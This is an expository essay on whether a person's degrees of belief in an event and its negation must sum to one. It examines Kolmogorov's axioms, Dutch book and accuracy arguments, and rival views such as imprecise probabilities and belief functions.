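# One probability per event: the complement rule, additivity and the limits of one-number belief

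## The complement rule and probability as degree of belief

Probability theory is the mathematics of uncertain events. In its standard form, it assigns each event a single probability between 0 and 1, and the probability of an event determines the probability that it does not happen. If the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.3, the probability of no rain is 0.7. This is the complement rule: P(not-A) = 1 − P(A).

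Many philosophers, statisticians and economists also use this mathematics as a theory of rational belief, in which the numbers stand for how confident a person is. In this theory, the complement rule means that a rational person's confidence in a claim determines their confidence in its denial. Critics think this is too strong and have developed other ways of representing uncertainty, some of which let a person have little confidence in a claim and little in its denial.

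### The axioms and the derivation

The standard axioms come from a short German book of 1933 by the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. Kolmogorov (1950), in *Foundations of the Theory of Probability*, its English translation, starts with the set E of all outcomes that count as possible. For two tosses of a coin these are HH, HT, TH and TT. An event is a set of outcomes, so "both tosses match" is the set containing HH and TT. Each event A has a number P(A), and the numbers obey three conditions:

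- P(A) is never negative.
- P(E) = 1, so an event that is certain to happen has the value 1.
- If A and B cannot both happen, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). This is additivity.

The complement rule takes two lines. Rain and no rain cannot both happen, and one of them must, so

P(rain) + P(no rain) = P(rain or no rain) = 1

P(no rain) = 1 − P(rain).

The sum on the left comes from additivity, and the 1 is the probability of an event that is certain. Kolmogorov also requires the collection of events to be closed under negation, so "no rain" has a probability whenever "rain" does.

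The complement rule is weaker than additivity. Suppose a marble may be red, blue or yellow, and someone has a degree of belief of 0.2 in each colour and 0.8 in each pair of colours. The values for every event and its negation then sum to 1, but "red or blue" has 0.8 where additivity requires 0.4. An argument for the complement rule alone therefore does not establish the full theory of probability. Additivity implies the complement rule when certainty has the value 1, so an argument against the rule also counts against additivity, unless it is an argument against using that value.

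### What the rule means for belief

On the standard view, a person's credence, or degree of belief, in a claim is a number from 0 to 1. If someone's credence in rain is 0.1, then by the complement rule their credence in no rain is 0.9. Assigning a low credence to a claim always means assigning a high one to its denial. Someone who assigns a low credence to rain in a distant city because they know nothing about the weather there is therefore nearly sure that the day will be dry.

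A person with a credence of 0.5 in rain considers rain as likely as no rain, like heads and tails on a coin known to be fair. A credence of 0.5 also cannot stand for "I cannot say", because a person with no idea about the colour of the marble would then have to give 0.5 each to red, blue and yellow, and the probabilities of three exclusive events cannot sum to 1.5. Terrence Fine made the general point in 1973, in a passage that Alan Hájek quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002): someone ignorant about a set of alternatives is also ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions, yet assigning equal probabilities at each level gives conflicting numbers.

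The philosopher Mark Kaplan draws a related distinction for preferences. An indifferent person has judged two options equally good, while an undecided person has made no such judgement. In the case of belief, a probability of 0.5 can represent the judgement that rain and no rain are equally likely, but no number from 0 to 1 can represent the absence of a judgement.

The rule also matters for choice, through the idea of expected value. The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. If f(ω) is the payoff in outcome ω and p(ω) is the probability of that outcome, then

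E(f) = Σ p(ω) f(ω),

with the sum running over all the outcomes. Take a deal that brings in £10 if it rains and costs £2 if it does not. At a credence of 0.3 in rain its expected value is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2, or £1.60. The 0.7 comes from the complement rule. If the weights were 0.3 for rain and 0.5 for no rain, the same formula would value a guaranteed pound at 80p.

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* introduces the idea of measuring credences by betting with a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. For a person whose credence in rain is x, the ticket's expected payoff is x × £1 + (1 − x) × £0 = £x. If the ticket is worth £x to that person, the price they would pay for it ought to reveal their credence.

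### Why the rule is obvious for frequencies

Kolmogorov justified additivity by counting. If we repeat a set of conditions n times, and A happens m₁ times and B happens m₂ times, never together, then "A or B" happens m₁ + m₂ times, so its proportion is the sum of the other two. For example, if 300 of 1,000 days are wet, the other 700 are dry, and the two proportions add to 1. Kolmogorov assumed that in a long run of trials the proportion will almost certainly be close to the probability, and concluded that it "seems appropriate" to make additivity an axiom. *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Vovk, 2026) suggests that he may have kept this link with frequencies as a separate principle because it offers a way, at least in theory, to measure probabilities and so to justify the axioms.

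On the frequency reading, probabilities are such proportions. John Venn identified them with proportions in actual finite classes, and Richard von Mises with the limits of proportions in endless hypothetical sequences. This reading guarantees the complement rule but assigns no probabilities to single cases. Von Mises held that "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to one person. A frequentist can therefore express "I cannot say" by refusing to give the event a number.

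The logical reading, which John Maynard Keynes and Rudolf Carnap defended, takes probability to be the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis. Carnap spread a total weight of 1 over complete descriptions of a small world, and defined the support that evidence e gives to hypothesis h as the weight of "h and e" divided by the weight of e. Suppose the world has three objects, each of which may have or lack some property. With the weights that Carnap preferred, learning that one object has the property raises the support for "the third object has it" from 1/2 to 2/3, and lowers the support for "the third object lacks it" to 1/3. The two values must sum to 1 because, in every description that fits the evidence, the third object either has the property or lacks it. But this argument assumes additivity when it assigns the weights, so it gives no reason to accept additivity to someone who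 doubts that the support for a claim and the support for its denial must add up to a fixed total.

### Why it needs an argument for beliefs

Personalism is the view that probability is a particular person's credence, or degree of belief. Augustus De Morgan wrote in 1847 that degree of probability ought to mean degree of belief. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey developed the modern form in 1926, followed by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage. Under personalism, two people may have different credences in rain without either being at fault, but each person's credences must be coherent, meaning that together they satisfy the probability axioms.

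Counting cannot establish the complement rule for degrees of belief, because nothing about a belief in rain and a belief in no rain makes them shares of one total. Schwarz treats the limits 0 and 1 as a convention, since a scale from 0 to 100 would do as well. Additivity is a substantive claim that needs defending, because it is easy to imagine a person whose credences do not add. If a credence were a feeling of conviction, it would be hard to see why two such feelings should sum to a fixed amount. Schwarz compares credence with mass. The number assigned to the mass of a chunk of iron gets its meaning from how many standard weights the iron balances against. A defence of additivity for beliefs needs some behaviour or aim that gives credences their numerical meaning in a similar way.

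According to Berkovitz's *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, de Finetti denied that objective probabilities exist, but he also held that the axioms must express what the notion of probability itself contains. He refused to treat them as conventions that mathematicians may choose for their elegance. Berkovitz also argues, against the common interpretation, that de Finetti used bets to measure existing opinions, not to define them.

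Ramsey's method of measurement shows how the complement rule can come out of such a scheme. Ramsey first builds a scale of utility, meaning how much a person wants each outcome, from choices between gambles on something like a coin toss, whose result the person does not care about for its own sake. Suppose that on this scale a good outcome has utility 10 and a bad one 0, and that the person is indifferent between a gamble (good if it rains, bad if not) and some sure outcome with utility 3. Ramsey's formula gives

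P(rain) = (3 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.3.

The same gamble, described from the other side, is "bad if no rain, good if rain", and the same formula gives

P(no rain) = (3 − 10) / (0 − 10) = 0.7.

The probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1 whatever the utilities are, as long as the good outcome is better than the bad one. So once the measurement has succeeded, the complement rule requires almost no further assumptions. The measurement itself requires a stronger assumption, that there is a sure outcome the person finds exactly as good as the gamble.

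Ramsey and some later writers proposed that good credences match the relevant proportions. If so, credences should add because proportions do. This argument may be enough for weather forecasts, where there are many similar days to count, but it is much less convincing for an event with no obvious class of similar cases.

### Three claims in one

The personalist view combines three claims that its defenders and critics often run together:

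- Belief has a numerical degree.
- One number is enough for each event.
- The numbers add.

The usual way of introducing credences, as fair prices, hides the assumptions that belief has a numerical degree and that this degree is a single number. De Finetti asks at what rate p a person would exchange a sum that depends on an event for the fraction p of that sum, and takes p as the person's probability. As Hájek notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this presupposes exactly one such rate for each event. A person might refuse to bet at all, or might buy a ticket only below 20 pence and sell it only above 40 pence. Because the fair-price definition already assumes a single number, the Dutch book theorem, which shows that incoherent prices expose a person to certain loss, supports only additivity.

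Doubts about measuring belief with numbers are old. George Boole thought it unphilosophical to claim that the strength of an expectation, as an emotion, could have a numerical standard. Even someone who accepts numbers can doubt that a belief should have a single exact one. Seamus Bradley, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), takes the claim that the world will be over four degrees warmer by 2080 and asks how strongly a rational person should believe it. If 0.75 seems about right, why not 0.75001? Those who accept one exact number per event may still think it should measure how far the evidence supports the event. Weak evidence could then give both the event and its negation low numbers.

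The main rivals differ in what they give up.

| View | Numerical degree? | One number enough? | Do the numbers add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comparisons only ("rain is likelier than snow") | No | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| Sets of probability functions | Yes | No | Within each function |
| Belief functions (degrees of evidential support) | Yes | Yes, but the number for A does not fix the number for not-A | Not in general |
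| Scales on which A and not-A can both score zero | Yes, or at least ranked grades | Yes, but the score for A may not fix the score for not-A | No |

An argument can therefore work against one rival but not another. A proof that single-number degrees of belief must be additive is a problem for belief functions, but someone who represents belief by a set of probability functions can accept the proof and apply it to every function in the set.

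### Sets of probabilities, and events with none

A credal set is a set of probability functions that together represent one person's state of belief. The lower probability of an event is the smallest value that any function in the set assigns to it, and the upper probability is the largest.

Bradley's example is an urn of ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. A simple credal set for the next draw has one probability function for each possible number of blue marbles, from 0 to 60. Each function gives red a probability of 1/3. Blue has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3, while not-blue has a lower probability of 1/3 and an upper probability of 1.

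The complement rule holds within each probability function. For example, if there are twenty blue marbles, blue has probability 2/9 and not-blue has 7/9. The rule fails for lower probabilities, since those of blue and not-blue are 0 and 1/3, which sum to 1/3 rather than 1. Instead, the upper probability of A is 1 minus the lower probability of not-A, because the function most favourable to A is also the least favourable to not-A. Expected values also form a range, so a ticket that pays £1 if blue is drawn has an expected value between £0 and about 67p.

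The lower and upper values leave out some of the information in the set. In every function in the set, the probabilities of blue and yellow sum to 2/3, but their separate ranges, each from 0 to 2/3, don't imply this.

A more drastic response to uncertainty is to hold that some events have no probability at all. Glenn Shafer, a statistician who helped to create the theory of belief functions, reports in *Comment* (2021) that two founders of modern probability and statistics took this view. R. A. Fisher wrote in 1956 that "in some cases no probability exists", and Kolmogorov stated in a 1951 Soviet encyclopedia article that not every event has a probability. This is consistent with Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms, which govern the events that have probabilities and which he applied to conditions that can recur any number of times. Shafer traces the attitude back to Jean Le Rond d'Alembert, who in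 1767 put physics, history, medicine, law and business among the subjects where mathematical demonstration is rare or impossible. He also notes that Jacob Bernoulli did not expect the probabilities of a thing and its contrary always to add to one.

Shafer contrasts all this with the view of Bayesian statisticians and philosophers, who reason from personal probabilities and have insisted for decades that a person can supply one for anything. According to Berkovitz, de Finetti was a little more careful and gave probabilities only to events whose occurrence someone could verify. Within that limit, though, his definition leaves no way to abstain, because it begins with an individual who is "obliged" to name a rate.

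## The betting argument: why prices on an event and its negation must sum to one

The betting argument for the complement rule treats a person's credence in an event as their fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens, meaning the price at which they would either buy or sell the ticket. If their prices for an event and its negation do not sum to £1, a trader who knows only those prices can offer them a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable at their own prices but together lose them money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that Frank Ramsey mentioned this possibility only in passing in 1926. In 1937 Bruno de Finetti called degrees of belief "coherent" if they leave no room for a Dutch book.

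### Two tickets

Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it wins, and a bettor prices a ticket on rain at 60p and a ticket on no rain at 50p. A trader sells the bettor both for £1.10. Exactly one ticket must win, so the bettor collects £1 and loses 10p. If the prices are 40p and 50p instead, the trader buys both tickets from the bettor for 90p, and the bettor owes £1 on whichever ticket wins, again losing 10p.

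| The bettor's trades | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the rain ticket at 60p | +40p | −60p |
| Buys the no-rain ticket at 50p | −50p | +50p |
| **Total** | **−10p** | **−10p** |
| Sells the rain ticket at 40p | −60p | +40p |
| Sells the no-rain ticket at 50p | +50p | −50p |
| **Total** | **−10p** | **−10p** |

If the two prices sum to s, the trader can make the difference between s and 1 on every pair of tickets by selling the pair when s is above 1 and buying it when s is below 1. This profit is zero only when the prices sum to exactly 1.

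A bettor whose prices break one of the other axioms also faces a sure loss. A bettor who puts a price of 90p on an event that is certain to happen will sell a ticket for 90p and then have to pay out £1 on it. A bettor with a negative price will pay someone to take a ticket, and may then have to pay out on it as well.

### From two tickets to additivity

Prices can pass the two-ticket test and still break additivity. Suppose a bettor's prices match the earlier degrees of belief about the red, blue or yellow marble, with a ticket on each colour at 20p and a ticket on each pair of colours at 80p. The trader can buy tickets on red and on blue from the bettor for 20p each and sell the bettor a ticket on "red or blue" for 80p, which leaves the bettor 40p down. If the marble is red, the bettor owes £1 on the red ticket and collects £1 on the combined one. The payoffs also cancel if it is blue, and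 no ticket pays if it is yellow, so the bettor loses 40p whatever the colour. If the price of "red or blue" were too low, say 30p, the trader would reverse every trade and make 10p.

The Dutch book theorem covers all these cases. If a person's fair prices break any of the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The mathematicians John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955: if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The reason is simple. Someone who buys a ticket on A at the price P(A) has an expected gain of

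P(A) × (1 − P(A)) − (1 − P(A)) × P(A) = 0,

and so does someone who sells it. The expected gain on any finite collection of such bets is therefore also zero, whereas a collection that lost money in every outcome would have a negative one. SIPTA's *Dominance and de Finetti's Coherence* (2022), a set of lecture slides from a summer school on imprecise probability, gives a more general version that applies to any uncertain quantity. Fair prices are coherent if and only if some finitely additive probability function yields each price as an expected value.

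The argument needs the converse as well as the theorem. As the philosopher Alan Hájek pointed out in 2005, wanting to avoid a sure loss gives people a reason to obey the axioms only if obeying them helps them do so. The converse must be worded carefully, because someone who knows that it is raining but still sells a ticket on rain at 90p is sure to lose 10p, even though prices of 90p for rain and 10p for no rain obey the axioms. One remedy is to count a loss as sure only if it does not depend on contingent facts such as the weather.

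### Buying prices and selling prices

A bettor with prices of 60p and 50p loses by buying both tickets, while one with prices of 40p and 50p loses only because they are also willing to sell at those prices. If 40p and 50p are just the most they would pay, a trader who sells them both tickets gives them a sure profit of 10p. Willingness to buy is therefore enough to show that the two prices must not sum to more than 1, but showing that they must not sum to less requires fair prices, at which the person will also sell. Critics of the complement rule mostly dispute the second claim, because they want someone with little evidence to be able to give low numbers to both rain and no rain.

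The bettor's buying prices still constrain their selling prices. Someone who sells a rain ticket at 50p gains 50p if it stays dry and loses 50p if it rains, just as if they had bought a no-rain ticket at 50p. So a bettor who will pay at most 50p for the no-rain ticket should ask at least 50p for the rain ticket, and one who will pay at most 40p for the rain ticket should ask at least 60p for the no-rain ticket. The lowest selling price for A is 1 minus the highest buying price for not-A, just as the upper probability of A is 1 minus the lower probability of not-A.

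The philosopher of science John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, traces the idea of doing without fair prices back at least to the statistician C. A. B. Smith in 1961. In a 1991 treatise, Peter Walley made one-sided prices the basis of a general theory of statistical reasoning. He takes a person's lower probability to be the highest rate at which they would bet on an event, and their upper probability to be the lowest rate at which they would bet against it. He rejects "the Bayesian dogma of precision" and holds that people with little information should leave a gap between the two rates. In the extreme case, the gap runs from 0 to 1 and the person accepts only bets they cannot lose.

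A trader cannot make a Dutch book against someone merely because they leave such a gap. One-sided prices are still constrained, since anyone who will pay 60p for one ticket and 50p for the other loses 10p whether or not they would also sell. The philosopher Adam Elga has argued that a cautious person may also turn down, one after the other, two bets that together guarantee a profit.

One personalist response is to treat the gap as vagueness. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, agrees that real beliefs are vague but follows Ramsey in setting this aside, on the view that good norms for precise beliefs also indirectly regulate vaguer ones. He adds that people who look into an important matter typically try to make their opinions more precise. This is a reasonable answer if the gap exists because the bettor has not finished thinking. It is less convincing against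 Walley, whose bettor lacks information and could not close the gap by thinking harder.

### Do fair prices already assume probabilities?

Norton objects to an earlier step in the betting argument, which requires people to express their beliefs as sums of money and so puts every belief on a single numerical scale. De Finetti called it a "trivial and obvious idea" that the terms on which someone would bet reveal their degree of belief. Ramsey was more careful, and admitted that many people thought belief could not be measured. Norton replies that belief is not betting, just as time is not the ticking of a clock. If belief were betting, an enlightened Buddhist with no material desires could not have beliefs.

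He also argues that the notion of a fair price has the probability axioms built into it. Imagine going down a list of names in a telephone directory and betting, at the same price q each time, that the person was born on a Monday. If a proportion r of them were, then

average gain for the buyer = r − q

average gain for the seller = q − r.

The two sides do equally well only if q = r, so the fair price must equal a frequency. Frequencies obey the axioms because they are proportions. Norton concludes that the Dutch book argument is circular, because anyone who grants that fair prices exist has already granted that they are probabilities.

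But this derivation relies on a strong sense of "fair", in which buyers and sellers come out even over many bets. The Dutch book theorem needs only a bettor who is willing to take either side. Such a bettor might buy or sell a bet on rain at 40p and a bet on no rain at 50p. The theorem is about people like this, whose prices are fair in the sense it requires but are not probabilities. Norton's proof therefore applies to people whose judgements of fairness are correct, which the betting argument does not assume.

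A narrower charge of circularity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Brian Hedden, is harder to answer. Why should someone with a credence of 0.4 in rain regard 40p as a fair price? The usual answer is that the expected gain at that price is zero:

0.4 × 60p − 0.6 × 40p = 0.

The 0.6 is supposed to be the bettor's credence in no rain, and it comes from the complement rule. Suppose that credence is 0.5 instead. At a price of x pounds, the rain ticket's expected gain, by the bettor's own credences, is 0.4(1 − x) − 0.5x, which is zero when x is 4/9, or about 44p. The same calculation gives about 56p for the no-rain ticket. Although the credences sum to 0.9, the two prices sum to £1, so the trader cannot make a book from this pair of tickets.

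This doesn't make the whole argument circular, because the complement rule is weaker than additivity. The bettor with the marble satisfies the rule and still loses 40p, so the argument can give someone who already accepts the complement rule a reason to accept full additivity. But if the argument needs the complement rule to turn credences into prices, it gives no independent support for that rule.

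Armendt answers objections of this type by saying that the Dutch book argument was never meant to show, without substantial assumptions, that people have degrees of belief that guide their actions. In his view, someone who denies that there are such beliefs has rejected the subject of the argument without finding a fallacy in it. He seems right, but this means the argument can persuade only people who already accept that each of their beliefs corresponds to one price.

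Norton accepts the argument where its assumptions hold. At a racetrack or in insurance, money is the natural measure, and every bet or policy that one party buys, another sells. An airline that buys the right to purchase fuel later at today's price has to put a figure on its uncertainty, and so does the trader who sells that right. If we ignore the small spread between buying and selling prices, these are fair bets, and the people who make them have good grounds for reasoning with probabilities. Norton denies that this gives everyone else a reason to do so.

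The conditions of trade also seem to matter. In *Rational Degree of Belief Ceases to Be Additive* (2022), the cognitive scientist Donald Bamber measures the strength of a belief by the prices at which a person would buy and sell a promissory note that pays one unit of money if the belief is true. He finds that rational degrees of belief are no longer additive when he moves the Dutch book argument to a different trading environment. If he is right, the wish to avoid a sure loss does not by itself make degrees of belief additive.

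### Bets that are acceptable only one at a time

A Dutch book contains several bets, and the argument assumes that someone who finds each of them acceptable will also accept them all together. Frederic Schick attacked this package assumption in 1986. Write V for the value that a bettor places on a ticket or a set of tickets. The book against the bettor with the marble depends on two equalities:

V(red ticket) + V(blue ticket) = V(both tickets together) = V("red or blue" ticket).

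The right-hand equality is hard to deny, because holding both tickets pays the same in every outcome as holding the combined one. The left-hand equality is an extra assumption. Someone who rejects it can value the pair and the combined ticket identically, and so refuse the Dutch book, even if their prices for the separate tickets do not sum to that value.

In Armendt's example, a person has $2 and needs $1 for the bus, but would prefer a $6 cab. They would risk $1 to win $6 if a die shows a six, or make the same bet on a five. They would take either bet alone but not both, because if they lost both they would have to walk home.

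Armendt replies that the payoffs should be in units of value, because dollars do not measure everything at stake, such as the walk home. Some people might still object that two possible losses together are worse than the sum of the two. Armendt answers that they should then also object to doubling the stake on a single bet, so their betting odds on the die would depend on how much money was involved. Yet how strongly someone believes that the die will show a six should not depend on the stakes. He thinks most doubts about the package assumption are really doubts about whether belief has a stable degree at all.

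The reply works for people who value a package at less than the sum of its parts, but not for those who value it at more, such as someone who will pay more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones. Armendt acknowledges that no other assumption of the argument appears to exclude this pattern, and asks for evidence that it is common enough to matter.

Someone whose prices break the complement rule may still avoid a Dutch book. They might price a rain ticket at 40p and a no-rain ticket at 50p, but pay £1 for the two together because the pair removes all the uncertainty. This does not look like a mistake. To make a Dutch book, a trader must get them to sell both tickets for 90p. If they consider the two sales together, they will see that they are exchanging a certain £1 for 90p, and refuse.

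### Sure gains, and the argument as a test of consistency

Incoherent prices that allow a sure loss also allow a sure gain. A bettor who prices tickets on an event and its negation at 60p and 50p could sell both to a generous trader for £1.10 and owe only £1. Hájek calls this a "Czech book". He reverses every bet to get a parallel argument that people ought to be incoherent, because only incoherent prices make a sure gain possible.

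He repairs the argument by assuming that people should accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. A coherent bettor who prices both tickets at 50p will then gladly buy them at 40p each if anyone offers them at that price, making a certain 20p. Both coherent and incoherent bettors can therefore make sure gains, but only incoherent bettors risk sure losses, which restores the asymmetry the argument needs.

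Most people never meet a trader who is out to exploit them, and anyone who does can decline to bet, so the losses in the betting argument need not happen. Many defenders therefore now read the sure loss as a vivid sign of an inconsistency that is present even if nobody bets, rather than as a warning about bookmakers. Brian Skyrms found this reading in Ramsey, who wrote that the choices of an incoherent person "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered".

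Armendt calls the fault "divided-mind inconsistency", in which a person gives two different evaluations to the same thing at the same time. The bettor with the marble values a bet on red or blue at 80p when it comes as one ticket and at 40p when it comes as two. The trader exploits this inconsistency by selling them the bet at the higher price and buying it back at the lower. Armendt does not think such a person must be foolish, or even that they should always correct the fault. A large enough reward for incoherence could make it rational to choose to have irrational beliefs.

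This reading answers the objection that the bets may never take place, but it still needs the package assumption, because only someone who adds up the values of separate tickets has given the same thing two different values. It also fits some violations of the axioms poorly. A person who hasn't heard that mathematicians have proved Fermat's Last Theorem may be less than certain that it is true. If necessary truths must have probability 1, this person is incoherent, but they need not have given anything two different values.

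David Christensen tried to show that the fault lies in the beliefs themselves. He imagined "simple agents", who care only about money and value each extra pound equally. Incoherent beliefs in such people support a set of bets that is bound to lose money. Christensen argued that these beliefs must be defective, and that they would be defective in anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the losing bets result from the beliefs and the preferences together, so the same beliefs might be harmless in a person with other preferences. It accepts that the Dutch book argument shows that incoherent people evaluate their options badly, provided that their credences are linked to bets in the way the argument assumes. A further argument is needed to show that rationality requires this link.

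### A lottery over all the whole numbers

De Finetti accepted additivity for any finite number of exclusive events but not for an infinite sequence of them. The usual illustration is a lottery in which someone draws one number from all the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and you have no reason to expect one number more than another, so you give every ticket the same price. If that price were 1p, additivity would put the price of a ticket on "one of the first 200 numbers" at £2, though it can pay no more than £1. Any other price above zero also gives a total above £1 once the group of numbers is large enough, so each ticket must have a price of zero. The prices of the individual tickets then add up to zero, but a ticket on "some number" is certain to win and has a price of £1.

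These zero prices satisfy finite additivity, because no finite group of numbers covers the whole lottery. They violate countable additivity, which extends the sum to an infinite list of exclusive events, because the zeros add up to 0 and the price on some number winning must be 1. Countable additivity therefore rules out treating all the numbers alike. De Finetti thought a rational person could treat them alike, and he and Leonard Savage both refused to require credences to be countably additive.

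There is also a Dutch book argument for countable additivity. The trader buys a ticket on every number from you at your price of zero, and you owe £1 on the winning ticket. But nobody could finish making and settling infinitely many bets, so the loss is purely theoretical. The argument can work only as a test of consistency, and it is hard to see why treating every number as equally likely is inconsistent.

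*Beyond finite additivity* (Howson, 2024) highlights Lester Dubins's result that rejecting countable additivity has a strongly paradoxical consequence. The complement rule does not depend on the dispute over countable additivity, because it concerns only an event and its negation, and finite additivity is enough for two events.

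## The accuracy argument and whether it can judge intervals

The accuracy argument replaces the loss of money with distance from the truth. A true claim has the value 1 and a false claim the value 0, and a credence is more accurate the closer it is to the claim's value. If a person's credences in a claim and its denial do not sum to 1, some other pair of credences is more accurate whether the claim is true or false, and is said to dominate theirs.

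De Finetti gave the first version of the argument in his later work. A person announces a number for each event and pays a penalty that depends on how far the number is from the truth. Some philosophers objected that avoiding a penalty is a practical goal, just like avoiding a sure loss to a trader. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce kept de Finetti's mathematics but dropped the payment. In his view, a believer should want accuracy for its own sake, so dominated credences are defective as beliefs.

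### Squared error

The usual penalty is squared error, or the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 to stop weather forecasters from shading their forecasts to get better ratings. For credences of x in A and y in not-A,

penalty if A is true = (1 − x)² + y²

penalty if A is false = x² + (1 − y)².

A credence of 0.6 in both an event and its complement gives a penalty of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whatever happens, while 0.5 in both gives 0.50. Credences that sum to less than 1 also do badly. For example, 0.2 in both gives 0.68. The accuracy argument excludes such low pairs without the assumption of fair prices that the betting argument needs to exclude them.

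A diagram shows why this works for every pair. Plot x along one axis and y along the other. If A is true, the perfect credences are at the corner (1, 0), and if A is false, they are at (0, 1). The penalty is the squared distance to whichever corner is correct, and the line x + y = 1 joins the two corners. From any point off this line, draw the perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras's theorem, the point where the perpendicular meets the line is closer to both corners, and each penalty falls by the same amount:

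reduction in penalty = (x + y − 1)² / 2.

For 0.6 and 0.6 this is 0.2² / 2 = 0.02, the difference between 0.52 and 0.50. No pair dominates a point already on the line, because moving along the line towards one corner means moving away from the other.

The argument extends to full additivity. The person with a credence of 0.2 in each colour of marble and 0.8 in each pair of colours satisfies the complement rule, but their total penalty over the six events is 1.44 whichever colour comes up. With 1/3 for each colour and 2/3 for each pair, the total would be 1.33.

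Joel Predd and his colleagues proved a more general theorem in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007). It covers any finite list of events and a large family of penalties, the strictly proper scoring rules. Any credences that break the probability axioms are dominated by some coherent credences, meaning that the coherent ones have a lower penalty in every possible outcome. Coherent credences are never dominated. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (2020) explains that accuracy theorists need both parts of the theorem, because being dominated is a fault only if it can be avoided.

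One objection is that the dominating credences may not fit the evidence. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.6 in both A and not-A, and knows that the chance of A is 0.6. The coherent pairs that dominate theirs all give A a credence between about 0.49 and 0.51. The pair that fits the evidence, 0.6 and 0.4, is not among them, because if A is false its penalty is 0.72, which is higher than the original pair's. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson have argued along these lines that accuracy and evidence can conflict. Joyce replied that rules of evidence matter only as means to accuracy. Even without this reply, the example shows only that dominance does not tell people which coherent credences to adopt, and the person's original pair still cannot be right.

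### How much depends on the scoring rule

Absolute error is a simpler measure of distance from the truth than squared error. It gives a penalty of (1 − x) + y if A is true and x + (1 − y) if A is false. The two penalties always sum to 2, so any change that lowers one raises the other by the same amount, and no pair of credences dominates any other. For example, the pairs (0.6, 0.6), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0) all have a penalty of 1 whether A is true or false.

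In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton varies the penalty by raising the error to different powers. The table shows which equal credences have the lowest penalty, first for rain and no rain, then for the three colours of marble.

| Penalty | Best equal credence in rain and no rain | Best equal credence in red, blue and yellow |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Cubed error | 0.5 | 0.41 |
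| Absolute error | All tie | 0 |
| Square root of error | 0 or 1 | 0 |

With two outcomes, every power above 1 favours credences that sum to 1, but with three or more, only the square does. Even a power of 2.01 or 1.99 gives totals slightly different from 1, and with 28 outcomes and a power of 4, the best equal credence is 1/4, for a total of 7. The case for the complement rule therefore depends less on the choice of penalty than the case for full additivity does, although absolute error undermines both.

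Norton concludes that accuracy alone establishes very little. A measure of accuracy has to balance rewarding confidence in what is true against penalizing confidence in what is false, and he sees no uniquely correct balance. In 1998 Joyce tried to narrow the choice with six conditions. One of them, Symmetry, excludes every power except the square, and Norton finds no reason for it apart from its result. By 2009 Joyce himself described the conditions as "not all well justified".

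### The defence of strictly proper rules

A better defence starts from how credences look to the person who has them. Someone with a credence of p in A can calculate the penalty they expect from any credence x:

expected penalty = p × (penalty for x if A is true) + (1 − p) × (penalty for x if A is false).

A scoring rule is strictly proper if, for every p, the expected penalty for a credence of x, calculated using p, is lowest only when x = p. Squared error is strictly proper. Absolute error isn't, because someone with a credence of 0.3 would expect a lower penalty with 0. Cubed error isn't either, because someone with a credence of 0.2 would expect a lower penalty with 1/3.

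In *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), Joyce argues that a person cannot reasonably keep a credence while expecting another to be more accurate. This principle excludes a measure of accuracy only if someone could reasonably hold the credences that the measure makes self-defeating, so Joyce adds a premise about known chances. Someone who knows that a die is fair should have a credence of 1/6 in each face, and similar cases exist for other probabilities. A measure of accuracy should therefore not rule out any coherent credences in advance. Together, the two requirements lead to strictly proper rules.

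Norton replies that this assumes the conclusion. Statisticians designed strictly proper rules to get honest reports from people whose beliefs were already probabilities, and the definition weights the two penalties by p and 1 − p. A short proof shows how much those weights do. If a person has the same credence x in A and in not-A, the total penalty in either outcome is

(penalty for x if true) + (penalty for x if false).

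This is twice the expected penalty at p = 1/2, so every strictly proper rule makes it smallest at x = 1/2. Credences of 0.6 and 0.6 get a larger total penalty than 0.5 and 0.5 because the definition of strict propriety already uses weights that sum to 1. Strict propriety also means that once we choose the penalty for confidence in a falsehood, the penalty for the same confidence in a truth is fixed up to a constant. If the penalty for a falsehood is x³ and full confidence in a truth has no penalty, the penalty for a truth must be x³ − 3x²/2 + 1/2. Full confidence in a falsehood then has a penalty of 1, while zero confidence in a truth has a penalty of only 1/2.

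The philosophers Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew made a similar complaint about Joyce's requirement, writing that it "accords a privileged status to probability functions". In 2016 Pettigrew offered a different defence, based partly on the principle that a person's total inaccuracy is the sum of the inaccuracies of their credences. Norton thinks this principle also needs an argument. It makes five errors of 0.1 as bad as four errors of 0.01 and one of 0.46, which is only one of many ways to compare an even spread of errors with a single large one.

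Norton is right about the weights, but personalists are not the only people who accept Joyce's premise about known chances. People who represent belief by credal sets also think that someone who knows the chance of rain is 0.3 should have credences of 0.3 in rain and 0.7 in no rain. They have no reason to want a measure of accuracy that rules out those credences. But they can ask why a measure chosen to suit known chances should also be used to judge beliefs about events whose chances nobody knows.

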